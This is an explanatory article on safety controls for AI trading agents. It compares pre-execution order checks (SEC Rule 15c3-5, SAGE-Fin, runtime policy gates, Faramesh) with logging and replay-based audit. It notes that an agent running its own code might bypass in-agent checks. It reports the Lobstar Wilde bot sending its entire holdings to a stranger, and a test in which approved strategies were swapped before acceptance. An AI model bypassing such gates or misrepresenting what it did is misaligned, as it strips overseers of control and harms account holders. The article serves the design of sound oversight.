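# Safety checks on AI trading agents under tight time limits: checking orders before they are sent, and replaying decisions afterwards

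## How an automated trading decision is made, and how long each step takes

Automated trading means letting software choose and place orders in a financial market without a person handling each one. For decades that software ran on fixed rules or small statistical models. In about 2022, according to *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, researchers began to build complete trading systems around a *language model*, the kind of text-generating AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. A *trading agent* is software that uses an AI model to choose trades and can send orders, directly or through a broker. Once an order has traded, the agent usually cannot take it back, so a review afterwards comes too late for that order. Checking the order before it is sent takes time, and prices move in the meantime.

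### One order, from price update to fill

An agent might follow a share trading near $50. The exchange keeps an *order book* for the share, a live queue of offers to buy and sell that have not yet traded. If the best offer to buy is $49.99 and the best offer to sell is $50.01, the *spread* is the two-cent gap between them.

Every change in the order book produces a message on the exchange's data feed. The message takes time to reach the agent's machine and more time to process, so the agent always acts on slightly old data. Xia and colleagues therefore set a rule that an agent acting at time t may use only the observation from t − δ, where δ is the processing delay. If a test on historical data leaves out δ, it gives the agent information it could not have had at time t.

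The next step is the decision. A language model may produce a target such as "raise this holding to 5% of the portfolio", which other code has to turn into an order. The order needs a side (buy or sell), a quantity, a price and a length of time for which it stays valid, and perhaps a schedule that spreads the purchase over five minutes. The price matters most for safety. A *market order* trades at once at whatever prices the order book offers. A *limit order* sets the worst acceptable price and waits if nobody will meet it. Much academic work skips this step and assumes that the agent traded at the day's closing price. Of the 80 systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 47 report how their orders would have executed.

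The order then goes to the *order gateway*, the last system it passes through before it leaves the firm or broker. The gateway is the natural place for a *pre-execution check*, a test that an order must pass before it goes to the market. The simplest kind compares the order with a *hard limit*, a fixed cap on price, size, exposure or loss that ordinary code enforces outside the model.

At the exchange, a matching engine pairs the incoming order with the best-priced offers in the book, usually oldest first at each price. Each resulting trade is a *fill*. Suppose the agent wants 1,000 shares, but only 600 are on sale at $50.01 and the next sellers are at $50.03. A market order buys 600 at $50.01 and 400 at $50.03, so the purchase itself pushes the price up, an effect called *market impact*. A limit order at $50.01 gets a partial fill of 600, and the other 400 join the queue of buyers. The agent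 must receive notice of a partial fill, a rejection by the risk check, or a timeout, or it will plan its next trade around a position it does not hold.

The 400 waiting shares also carry a risk. If bad news breaks and the share is suddenly worth $49.60, sellers will hurry to trade with anyone still offering to pay $50.01. An agent that is slow to cancel its order will then buy the rest of its shares for more than they are worth. Traders call this *adverse selection*, the tendency of an out-of-date order to fill just when the price has moved against it.

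### How much time there is

The *latency budget* is the longest time, from receiving market data to the order's arrival, at which the decision is still worth acting on. With B for the budget, the steps have to satisfy

T(decide) + T(check) + T(send) ≤ B

so a check gets only what deciding and sending leave over. Xia and colleagues put the same condition in terms of decay: if computing takes longer than the opportunity lasts, the trade is invalid however profitable it looked on paper.

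*Staleness* is the age of the information that a decision or check relies on, measured when the order takes effect. For example, if an order reaches the exchange 300 milliseconds after the gateway confirms that the account holds enough cash, another order may have spent that cash in between. Programmers call the interval between checking a fact and acting on it the *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*.

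*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) collects typical figures for how long the steps take in older trading styles, alongside a timing of TradingAgents, an open-source design with more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. In TradingAgents, copies of a language model play the analysts, researchers and risk managers of an investment firm, who debate before the system decides on a trade.

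| System or trading style | Time | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | under 0.1 milliseconds | Typical value from the literature, in Wang and Saxena |
| Ordinary algorithmic trading | under 100 milliseconds | Typical value, same source |
| One call to a small language model | hundreds of milliseconds | Stated without a measurement by Xia and colleagues |
| Trading within the day | about 1 second | Typical value, in Wang and Saxena |
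| Trading over days | about 10 seconds | Typical value, same source |
| One TradingAgents decision | over 240 seconds | Measured by Wang and Saxena, median of five runs |

Only the last row is a measurement, and it is a lower bound because Wang and Saxena used the smallest model that the release supports and its shortest reasoning setting. They found no code for submitting orders to a broker in any of the seven public releases they inspected, including TradingAgents, so the four minutes end with a decision, and a live system would still have to send the order. All 15 academic designs in their review wait on the model and on outside data services, and ten also wait on messages between agents. These counts come from reading the designs and don't include durations.

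Wang and Saxena use the ten-second figure in two different senses, in one place as the typical delay of daily trading and in another as the reaction time that suffices for it. A fund that decides once a day, on the evening's closing prices, has until the market opens next morning, so four minutes of debate does it no harm. Seconds start to matter when the fund needs to exit a position during a crash. In 2000 a fake press release took $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, an American technology company, in 16 minutes, and a single TradingAgents decision would have taken a quarter of that time.

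### What "tight" means for different agents

The fastest systems run on if-then rules, precomputed tables or small neural networks, often with fewer than 100,000 parameters, and must decide within microseconds to milliseconds. Xia and colleagues call this "reactive" control and reserve the term for systems without a language model, because even a lightweight one is too slow for high-frequency trading. Reactive systems need this speed because a rival may take an offer first, even though a share's price barely drifts in a tenth of a millisecond. A safety check in such a system has time for a few comparisons against stored numbers.

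Language-model agents trade over minutes to days. Some reason step by step for several seconds before each trade. Others plan for minutes or hours, exploring many possible sequences of trades before they settle on one. For them the price itself is the problem. A rough calculation shows the size of it. Assume that the $50 share has a typical daily move of 2%, or $1, over a trading session of 23,400 seconds, and that its price wanders randomly. The typical move then grows with the square root of time, and over 240 seconds it comes to

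$1 × √(240 / 23,400) ≈ 10 cents

which is five times the spread in the example. Over 300 milliseconds it is about a third of a cent. So an extra model call to check the order adds little to the delay of an agent that has already spent four minutes thinking, at least in a calm market. The trouble is what the check looks at. If it reviews the decision against the same four-minute-old prices, it confirms an old picture.

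In a hybrid, a language model sets a goal, such as cutting technology holdings by a fifth, and fast code breaks the goal into orders and times them. Xia and colleagues recommend a version they call a cascaded controller, in which a router classifies the state of the market and hands control to fast stop rules in a crash and to slow planning in calm periods. They combined ideas from existing systems and did not test the whole design. A hybrid's order can use a price that is a millisecond old to pursue a goal that was set an hour ago, and a gateway that checks only price and size will not detect whether the goal is out of date. If the router is itself a language model, the fast stop rules cannot start until the model has classified the market as crashing.

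### Where agents trade in late 2026

Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all offered AI trading agents to retail customers during 2026, according to a comparison of their terms by Finder, a consumer-finance site. From late May, Robinhood customers could connect their own agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that gives authorised agents access to outside data and services. The Information reported that the agent trades a set sum in a dedicated account, without a human approving each transaction. In September, Robinhood added agents that users can start inside its app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*.

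Robinhood reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July. At its Houston summit, scheduled for September 29 and 30 (Robinhood, 2026), it said over 150,000 customers had agents, which used its tools nearly 30 million times a day, according to finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026). That is about one in 190 of its customers with funded accounts, based on the total of 28.7 million in Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* (2026). Their agents averaged some 200 tool uses per customer per day, or one every two minutes if they all fell within US stock-market hours. A tool use may be only a price lookup, and the average doesn't show how use varies between customers. Still, these agents seem to work over minutes rather than microseconds.

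All five brokers leave the risk of a bad decision with the customer, but they offer different kinds of protection. According to Finder, Coinbase confines the agent to an isolated sub-account where the user sets capital limits and caps on trade size. Robinhood also separates the money, but relies more on measures taken after a trade. It notifies the customer, and support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account and does not describe a separate one.

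An accident outside these platforms shows why the difference matters. On February 22, an AI trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, which had been running for three days or less, sent its entire holdings to a stranger on the social network X instead of a small tip. By the bot's own account, it lost about a quarter of a million dollars. Broker settings could not have prevented this because the bot was not a broker's customer. A cap like Coinbase's in the bot's wallet would have blocked the transfer, whereas a perfect log would only have helped explain the loss afterwards.

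Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led a June 23 letter to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator. The lawmakers asked him 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. They asked whether the SEC has required or recommended protections such as position limits, order-size limits, trade approval procedures and transaction logs. They also asked about herding, the risk that agents with similar training all trade the same way at once, and whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents act on outdated information, which the brokers acknowledge in their own disclosures. The letter prints seven names, but the press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), lists an eighth, Brittany Pettersen. No public reply had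 appeared when Finder published its comparison.

The SEC's later statements are more general. Jarvis (2026) reported in *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* that the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told advisers in October not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and said that guidance might come too late. Four days after that report, the SEC's examiners published their priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The examiners will assess whether firms' use of AI fits their legal duties and public disclosures, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). Foster and Sherman had asked about agents that customers bring to a broker, which are not obviously the broker's own use of AI.

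The Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown. Wang and Saxena cite this warning and a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. A *kill switch* is a control that stops an agent, a firm or a whole market from trading, and it works without input from the model.

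Large institutions keep people closer to the decision. At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can carry out a trade once a financial adviser has agreed on it with the client, Anand and Bautzer report in *Les banques de Wall Street multiplient les assistants numériques*. They also cite a June survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 51% of banks were testing AI agents. Professional traders do not expect agents to replace them soon, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026). They are forecasting the future of their own jobs, which is a reason for some caution, but the UBS arrangement is consistent with their view.

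### The problem and three answers to it

An AI trading agent acts on information that is already ageing and places orders that it usually cannot reverse, and any safeguard that adds time for thought makes the information older. One approach is to check every order before it is sent and accept the delay, because nothing done later can undo an executed trade. Another is *replay-based governance*, which lets the agent trade at full speed, records its decisions, and oversees it mainly through analysis of the record and *replay*. Replay means running a recorded decision again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the record. A third approach relies on hard limits and kill switches that work without the model or its reviewers, on the view that neither can be relied on in the seconds that count. Supporters of these approaches disagree about how much a delay costs, how soon a check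 goes stale, what anyone can verify in the time available, what a replay can establish about a past decision, and whether explaining one failure helps to stop the next one in time.

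## The case for checking every order before it is sent

The case for checking first is that a bad order is harder to undo than a wrongly stopped one. An agent can resend a good order that a check stopped, having lost some time and perhaps a better price, but a trade made on a bad order usually stands. Exchanges do cancel some trades afterwards, and the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (November 2010) gives two examples. In September 2008 a single firm's mistaken orders briefly cut Google's share price by 93%, and in January 2010 mistaken trades cut the share price of Rambus, a chip designer, by about 35%. Exchanges cancelled trades in both cases. But the rules they applied to Rambus cover "clearly erroneous" trades, and a purchase at the going price looks normal to an exchange even if the agent made it for a bad reason. On this view, the only control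 that prevents such a loss is a check that every order must pass before it is sent and that the model cannot override.

### How US brokers came to check every order

Only a registered broker can be a member of a US stock exchange, so everyone else trades through one, under a code that identifies the broker. By 2009 some brokers let large clients, such as hedge funds, use that code to send orders to the exchange without going through the broker's systems. In the most extreme cases, which traders called "naked" access, no filter checked the orders.

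Naked access attracted clients partly because it was faster. Some trading systems by then responded in under a millisecond, and sending orders through the broker's computers added delay. Clients could also save on fees and keep their strategies confidential. The research firm Aite Group put naked access at 38% of daily US share volume, while Lime Brokerage cited estimates from 10% to 38%, so nobody seems to have known its size well. The broker remained legally responsible for every order sent under its code, including orders it could not see.

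The SEC illustrated the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Each order is an unremarkable $6,000, so a cap on order size would let them all through. A $1 million credit limit checked against the running total would catch the program at the 167th order, about a sixth of a second after it starts.

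SEC Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, ended naked access by requiring every broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks before an order is sent. One check compares the order with the client's credit limit, or with a capital limit if the broker is trading for itself. Another rejects duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong, as when someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 types 2 shares at $2,000. Others enforce trading halts and short-selling rules, block securities that the client may not trade, and keep unauthorised people off the system.

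The credit check counts orders when they are sent, before any trade occurs. Goldman Sachs had suggested counting only executed orders. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up exposure quickly, though it lets a broker count an order at less than full value if a well-monitored model shows that the order is unlikely to trade. A broker may also divide a client's limit among exchanges. A $1 million limit split equally among five exchanges gives each $200,000, and credit left unused at one can't be used at another. The client loses some usable credit, but each check needs only one local number and no data from the other four exchanges.

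The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It may buy the software from a supplier that is independent of the client, but only the broker's own staff may change a limit during the day. The SEC reasoned that a client in charge of its own limits would be policing itself. One exception lets a broker hand certain regulatory checks to a client that is itself a registered broker. By the same reasoning, a trading agent that takes the client's place may propose a trade but must have no way to change the settings that determine whether the trade is sent.

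The rule also provides for review after the trade. Surveillance staff must receive a report of each execution immediately, but they may search for fraud and manipulation later. The SEC described the reports as a supplement to the pre-trade checks.

### What the checks cost in time

Critics told the SEC that the rule would slow trading and reduce liquidity, the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The SEC agreed that it probably would, and that it might limit algorithmic trading at some smaller firms, but judged that the protection outweighed these drawbacks and adopted the rule. It had no measurement to support that judgment. In its release, the SEC estimated that the technology would initially cost an average of $51,000 per broker, but it did not estimate the delay.

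Wedbush Securities, a broker, gave a better answer in its comment letter, arguing that nobody gains speed by skipping the filters if every order has to pass the same ones. An equal delay doesn't change the sequence in which orders arrive, though prices still move while the check runs.

High-frequency trading gives a rough upper limit on the delay the checks add. Wang and Saxena put its typical time at under 0.1 milliseconds, and firms that trade this way on US exchanges also have to pass the rule's checks. The checks therefore presumably take less than 0.1 milliseconds, unless the typical figure leaves out the time an order spends with the broker. That speed is plausible because most of the checks compare an order with a few stored numbers, which simple software or a purpose-built circuit can do without data from outside the machine.

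Brokers had until July 14, 2011 to comply. The SEC (2011) reported that three industry groups had asked for more time to build the credit limits. The requirements still applied in September 2025, when the SEC renewed the related paperwork, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* (2025). The rules did not prevent every accident. The best-known failure is the runaway orders at the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

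### What a language model adds to the problem

An AI agent's order on a US stock exchange therefore passes a check before it is sent. That check would probably stop an order for a hundred times the intended quantity. It would let through an order of ordinary size based on last year's results, because the order does not show why the agent wants the shares. The rule also does not cover a crypto wallet like Lobstar Wilde's, because it applies to brokers and to securities.

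Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, describe how bad orders can arise even when every fact the model read was correct. The model may read that a share has momentum and turn this into "buy now". It may calculate how much the account can borrow using a snapshot of the portfolio that predates the latest trades. Or it may find that the system has set money aside for a trade and treat this as permission to trade. They propose SAGE-Fin, a design published in August 2026. Before an order is sent, SAGE-Fin checks whether that exact order has permission at that moment, however persuasive the agent's explanation is.

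SAGE-Fin first converts the agent's proposal into a structured record, called a *typed candidate*, using code that always gives the same output for the same input. The record lists the type of action, the level of permission requested, the evidence that type of action requires, and the effects it must not have. A live trade may require a fresh price, the user's authorisation, tests of the strategy on historical data, and an estimate of slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price paid. SAGE-Fin stops any proposal that the code cannot convert.

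The next step compares the required evidence with what the system holds. Any evidence that is missing, out of date or unapproved counts as *coverage debt*. Some debt blocks the order, and some only limits how the order may be used. From most to least restricted, the levels are blocked, diagnostic use, educational use, a simulated "paper" trade and a small live trade. The model may suggest new kinds of evidence, but only entries the firm has approved can clear a debt.

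The system then works out a cap. On a single scale such as size, the rule amounts to

cap = min(order type, evidence, account and market state, market regime)

where the *regime* is a statistical estimate of whether the market is normal, volatile, stressed or short of buyers and sellers. Because the formula takes the strictest value, a strong buy signal cannot make up for a missing risk limit.

If the order fits under the cap, a trusted part of the system issues a *receipt*. The receipt contains a *hash* of the order, a short code computed from its text that changes if anyone alters a character. It also lists the account, the cap, an expiry time and the conditions that must still hold when the order is sent. Receipts for setting money aside are separate from receipts for execution, and the gateway accepts only execution receipts.

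SAGE-Fin checks again at the gateway. It rebuilds the candidate from current information, recomputes the hashes and tests the receipt's expiry and conditions. The request must fit under both the cap written in the receipt and the current cap. If any test fails, the agent has to apply for a new receipt, because it cannot repair the old one by attaching new evidence.

### One order, with a quote that expires midway

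Suppose the agent wants to buy 200 of the $50 shares from the earlier example, and the firm treats a price quote as fresh for two seconds. SAGE-Fin starts from a maximum size, here 1,000 shares, and multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1 for each source of risk. If stress in the portfolio gives 0.8 and money already reserved for other trades gives 0.5, with no reduction for missing evidence or for the market regime, the result is

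1,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 400 shares

The system rounds this down to the next permitted size, say 250, so an order for 200 fits. The times below are equally invented.

| Seconds after the quote | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The best offer is $50.01 | The two-second clock starts |
| 0.4 | The agent proposes to buy 200 shares at up to $50.01 | The slippage estimate is missing, so SAGE-Fin allows only a paper trade |
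| 0.9 | The estimate arrives | The debt clears and a live trade becomes possible |
| 1.0 | The system issues a receipt for this exact order | The receipt holds while the quote is under two seconds old |
| 2.3 | The order reaches the gateway | The quote has expired, so the gateway refuses |
| 2.4 | A new quote shows the best offer at $50.06 | The agent proposes again or drops the trade |

A system that checked only at 1.0 seconds would have sent the order at 2.3 seconds. Sellers were by then asking $50.06, so the order would have waited at $50.01, exposed to adverse selection. The second check shortens the time-of-check to time-of-use gap from 1.3 seconds to the time the order takes to travel from the gateway to the exchange. It doesn't protect an order that passes and then waits in the order book while the information behind it gets older. Such an order needs its own time limit or an agent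 that cancels quickly.

A fresh price quote is not enough if the analysis behind the order is old, as it would be after four minutes of debate in TradingAgents. SAGE-Fin can catch this only if the firm also sets an expiry for the analysis, for instance by requiring that no news about the company being traded has appeared since the analysis began. The firm has to think of this requirement in advance, because SAGE-Fin does not identify missing checks.

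### How well SAGE-Fin has been shown to work

Tang and colleagues wrote 616 test cases, most of them generated by combining different levels of freshness, market stress, losses and position size. Each case includes the decision their rules require, and the prototype's approval or rejection matched it in all 616. Since the same team wrote the rules and the answers, the result shows that the code follows its specification. It does not show that the specification stops harmful orders or lets good ones through, and the team does not claim that it does. The cases were also structured records rather than text from a language model, so they avoid much of the difficulty of interpreting an agent's proposal.

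Comparing versions of the system is more informative. In eight cases, conditions worsened after a valid receipt was issued, and the full system refused all eight at the gateway. A version without the second check approved 61 of the 587 cases that the full rules reject. That number depends on how the team composed the cases, so it is weak evidence of how often live orders go stale. But the results confirm that checking at the moment of use catches orders that an earlier check lets through.

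SAGE-Fin has also run live at an unnamed digital-asset platform, where it checked replies to customers, not orders. A team separate from the developers reviewed it and reached a "strongly positive" conclusion about its usefulness and its fit with the work, but the published account gives no error rates. The gate for orders exists only as a prototype, and nobody has reported how long its checks take, although its receipts could expire within seconds. Three of the six authors work in the industry, at OpenAsk, the crypto exchange Binance and the Bank of Hebei.

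The paper also proves that no order can leave without a valid receipt, assuming that every order passes through the gate and that the code, the clocks and the data feeds are trustworthy. The prototype does not mark receipts as used, so an agent that sent the same order again after a timeout, while the receipt was still valid, could buy 400 shares instead of 200. The Market Access Rule's check for duplicate orders covers this kind of mistake, which is a good reason to keep the older checks behind the new ones.

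### Prevention as the target, detection as the fallback

In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) make the same case for business agents in general. They separate *prospective* checks, which evaluate an action before it happens, from *retrospective* checks, which read the logs afterwards and can only detect violations. They aim for prospective checking and treat retrospective checking as the fallback for an organisation that cannot intercept its agents' actions, for instance because an outside supplier runs the agents and provides only logs. They see no need to choose between the two, since prospective checks produce logs anyway, and reviewers can use what they find in the logs to tighten the checks an agent must pass before its next task.

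Their reason for stopping at every step is that many violations only appear in a sequence. An agent on the advisory side of a bank may read about a pending deal, and it may delegate work to an agent on the trading side, but doing one after the other can breach the barrier between the two departments. So each policy takes the form

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P is what it has done so far in the task, s\* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a shared record covering all the organisation's agents. The output is the probability that the step would break the policy. In these terms a cap on order size depends only on s\*, while the SEC's running total also needs P. That is why only the running total catches 120,000 small orders.

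Kaptein and colleagues also argue that a check counts as enforcement only if it sits outside the agent and every action has to pass through it. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a bad action less likely but cannot prevent it. A check inside the agent's own program is weak if the agent can write code that bypasses it. A human reviewer with a long queue and little time may approve requests without examining them properly. In trading, this implies that the gateway, not the agent, should hold the password to the brokerage account. Even then, Kaptein and colleagues treat full coverage as an assumption about the system's design, since an agent that can run its own code might find another route.

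Their way of combining policies could cause trouble on a trading desk. The overall score is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each give an order a 5% chance of being a violation, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the order may fail the check even though no single policy rates a violation as likely. The paper acknowledges this problem. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so it counts ten versions of the same concern as ten separate risks.

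The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kaptein and Khan expect the checks to add little to the time a language model already takes, but they give no measurements. They are affiliated with Kyvvu, which makes the software they use as an example. In that software, the agent calls the checking engine before each step. This meets the paper's standard of enforcement only if the agent cannot skip the call.

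### When the check does the harm

Kaptein and colleagues want the system to block an action whenever the check fails or times out. This is safe for most office work, because an unsent email rarely does damage, but blocking a trade can lose money. If an agent needs to sell 10,000 shares in a falling market, and a stuck check holds up the order while the price drops from $50 to $49.60, the delay costs $4,000. More thorough checks make this worse, because every extra source they consult takes time.

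The problem is more severe in SAGE-Fin. Its regime factor and maximum order size both fall to zero when the market looks stressed or illiquid, or when the estimate of the regime is too uncertain. The formula does not distinguish orders that open positions from orders that close them, so a firm that applied it literally would prevent its agent from selling in a crash.

Supporters of pre-execution checks reply that the last check can be small and fast if the slow work happens earlier. SAGE-Fin gathers its evidence before it issues a receipt, so the gateway mostly has to compare hashes, times and caps. It must still rebuild the candidate, which is quick only if the code that does it is quick. Kaptein and colleagues keep a short running summary of each task, such as how many steps the agent has taken and whether anyone has approved the action, so no check has to reread the whole history. Checks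 that depend only on the agent's identity are run once, before the task begins. The SEC's separate limits for each exchange save time in a similar way. A last check this fast can confirm that a quote is fresh but cannot judge whether the idea behind the trade is sound.

The same reply can deal with sales in a crash. SAGE-Fin lets a firm declare special cases in advance, each with its own conditions, so the firm could give orders that reduce a position their own type, with a much shorter list of required evidence. The gateway needs only one stored number, the current holding, to recognise such an order. But two sales in quick succession can each look like a reduction and together sell more shares than the account owns. The gateway therefore has to subtract each sale from the holding when it sends the order, without waiting for the fill, just as the SEC requires brokers to count orders against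 a credit limit.

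## The case for recording decisions and replaying them afterwards

A check fast enough for the gateway compares an order with a few stored numbers. Supporters of replay-based governance argue that this comparison misses many of an AI trading agent's faults, and that finding them requires a full record of past decisions and time to search it.

### Faults that no single order reveals

Suppose an agent buys the $50 share from the earlier example, 200 at a time, and reacts to news slightly too late. On average, the price falls by one cent in the four minutes after each purchase. But the share typically moves about 10 cents in four minutes anyway, so nobody could tell from one purchase, or from ten, that anything was wrong. If the purchases are independent, the average over n of them has a typical error of 10/√n cents. The one-cent loss stands out once it is twice that error:

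1 ≥ 2 × 10/√n, so n ≥ 400

No matter how long it takes, a check before an order is sent can't find this fault, because the evidence doesn't exist until the agent has traded hundreds of times. By the 400th purchase, the fault has cost 400 × 200 × $0.01 = $800, which is a tolerable amount to lose before finding it.

Market manipulation can also be impossible to detect from a single order. Placing a large order and then cancelling it is not unusual, but doing so fifty times, each time just before trading in the other direction, looks like an attempt to mislead others about demand.

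A review after trading also has time for much more work than a check before an order is sent. US stock exchanges close for 17.5 hours between one regular weekday session and the next, long enough to run a four-minute TradingAgents decision about 260 times in a row. A reviewer could use that time for tests that don't fit between a decision and its order, such as removing one news article to see whether the agent still buys, or giving the same inputs to a different model.

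Finally, a record helps the firm explain a trade, which it has to do when a customer complains or a regulator asks. Without one, the firm could only ask the model, which may generate a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the decision.

### What a replay needs

To run a decision again, the firm has to save whatever could have changed it, in the form the agent received it. A log of trades alone doesn't contain enough information for this.

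| What the firm saves | For the 200-share order | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | The $50.01 quote and its time of arrival | Data suppliers correct their figures later, and the agent never had the corrected ones |
| Model and prompt version | The exact release, settings and instructions | The supplier may have replaced the model since |
| Tool results | The answer to "how many shares do we hold?" | Asking again returns today's holding |
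| State | Cash, positions and waiting orders | Limits depend on these totals |
| Rule version | The two-second limit on the age of quotes | The firm may have changed the limit since |
| Timestamps | Quote at 0.0 seconds, gateway at 2.3 | Staleness is a difference between two times |

The reviewer also needs to know the order of events. Suppose the agent looks up its holding at almost the same moment as a notice of a new fill arrives. If the lookup came first, the agent planned with an outdated holding through no fault of its own, but if the notice came first, it ignored information it had already received. Timestamps alone may not show which came first, because the clocks on two machines can disagree by more than the gap between the events. A simple remedy is to number every message as it reaches the agent and record, with each decision, the number of the last message the agent had processed.

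To run the decision again, the reviewer restores the saved state, supplies the saved inputs in their original order and answers every tool call with the logged response. The replay must have no connection to the broker, or it could send a second, real order.

The reviewer can then either reuse the model's saved answer or call the model again. Reusing the saved answer reruns only the ordinary code around the model, which is enough to find a bug that turned "5% of the portfolio" into the wrong number of shares. Calling the model again also tests its reasoning, but a language model can answer the same question differently the second time, so a mismatch does not prove that the record is wrong.

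A firm can also test a new rule on recorded decisions. Suppose it has 10,000 recorded orders, of which 50 relied on an outdated holding and lost an average of $300 each. A proposed rule would have stopped 45 of the 50, along with 400 sound orders that earned $20 each. The rule would have prevented $13,500 in losses and given up $8,000 in profits, so on this record it is worth adopting. The reviewer has to replay the orders in sequence and update the holding after each one, because blocking one order changes the holding the agent's next decision is based on. The result is an estimate, since the agent might have reacted to a blocked order by trying something else.

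### Replaying the permission without the reasoning

The decision to permit an action is much easier to repeat than the reasoning that led to the action. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, January 2026) describes a system that makes only the permission decision repeatable. The system is a gate for AI agents in general, and like SAGE-Fin it checks each action before the agent can carry it out. Fatmi designed its log so that a reviewer can re-evaluate old actions under new rules.

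Faramesh first converts the agent's proposal into a standard form that lists who is acting, the system and object affected, the operation, its parameters, how far the effects could spread and the context. The conversion drops the agent's explanation and removes differences in wording. In Fatmi's example, three requests to send the same email differ in the order of their fields, a stray space and an empty extra field. After conversion, all three have the same text and therefore the same hash.

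The decision is then

d = Eval(A, P, S)

where A is the action in standard form, P is the set of rules and S is the state of the system, such as how much the agent has already spent. The result d is permit, defer or deny. Fatmi advises against letting the evaluator fetch anything over the network while it decides, because the answer could then depend on something outside A, P and S. If a person approves a deferred action, the approval becomes part of S and Faramesh evaluates the action again. The same three inputs therefore always give the same result, however unpredictable the model is.

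To test a new set of rules P′, a reviewer computes Eval(A, P′, S) without calling the model. In Fatmi's worked example, Faramesh deferred an email. Replaying that decision under the same rules and state gives the same result, while tighter rules or a changed state lead to a denial.

Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits the 17th entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the 18th. A person who controls the whole log could still hide the edit by recomputing every later entry, so an outsider has to keep a copy of a recent hash. The sample entry in the paper stores the state only as a hash, which can confirm that a saved copy is genuine but can't restore a lost one, so a firm that wants to replay decisions must keep the state itself.

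Because the conversion drops the agent's explanation, a replay in Faramesh can show whether an agent had permission to buy 200 shares but not why it tried to buy them. To record that, the firm needs a second log of the prompts, tool results and model output. The guarantee also depends on the same instruction always being converted to the same standard form. The worked example starts from structured requests, but if a firm used a language model to convert free text, the form might not always be the same.

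Faramesh treats requests with the same standard form as one action. In a test with a million copies of a request, it never carried out the action twice. This prevents the double purchase that SAGE-Fin's reusable receipts would allow, but an agent that deliberately ordered 200 shares twice would get only 200. To allow both orders, a trading firm would have to give each new order its own number and reuse that number only when resending the order.

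Fatmi, who works at Faramesh Labs, timed the prototype on one desktop-class computer. Writing the log entry took a median of 0.71 milliseconds, and more than 3.18 milliseconds in the slowest 5% of cases. The whole decision took a median of 2.24 milliseconds. The test used simulated requests for tasks such as email, billing and databases, but not trading. The delay would be negligible for an agent that takes seconds to decide. A high-frequency trader has less than 0.1 milliseconds in total, so it would need a much faster log or would have to write the entry after sending the order. If the machine failed before writing them, the entries from just before the failure would be missing.

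Fatmi does not think a log can replace a check made before an action is carried out. He argues that ordinary monitoring tools, which would include a log of fills, record only the effects of actions, so nobody can use them to determine whether a new policy would have allowed an action. But Faramesh also has a "shadow" mode, which evaluates and records every action without blocking any. A reviewer could replay the record from an agent running in that mode, which is what supporters of replay-based governance want.

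### Whether anyone can use the record

Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, tested how much the organisation of a record matters. Their system, QuantHarness, which appeared in October 2026, uses a language model to turn a written request for a trading strategy into code, then tests the code on historical prices. QuantHarness develops strategies and does not send live orders, so the results provide little evidence about replay at trading speed.

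QuantHarness works in stages. It writes down its interpretation of the request, finds the data, writes the code, and runs the validation and historical tests. A review step called the Judge then recommends accepting the strategy, returning to an earlier stage or giving up. A separate control layer checks the evidence before that recommendation takes effect. It also saves the output of every stage, including versions that later failed.

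The team took 44 records from an earlier experiment on 30 tasks. In 14 of those tasks, they had swapped the strategy for another after the Judge approved it and before the system locked it in. QuantHarness caught all 14 swaps when its identity check was on and accepted all 14 when it was off. A useful record therefore has to include both the version the Judge approved and the version the system accepted.

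A language model acting as auditor then had to find specific pieces of evidence. It received each record in three layouts, with the same number of lookups for each.

| Layout of the record | Evidence located exactly | Records replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by workflow stage, with links | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without the organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

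In each replay, the system repeated the validation and historical tests but reused the Judge's saved recommendation. Like Faramesh, it repeated the steps around the model without running the model again.

The zero result for the unorganised files makes them look worse than they are. They contained the same information, and a replay counted only if it met several conditions at once, so an auditor allowed more lookups might have replayed some decisions successfully. The team that ran the test also designed the winning layout. But a firm that wants to explain a loss before the market reopens would also have limited time, and live agents such as Robinhood's produce a lot to search through.

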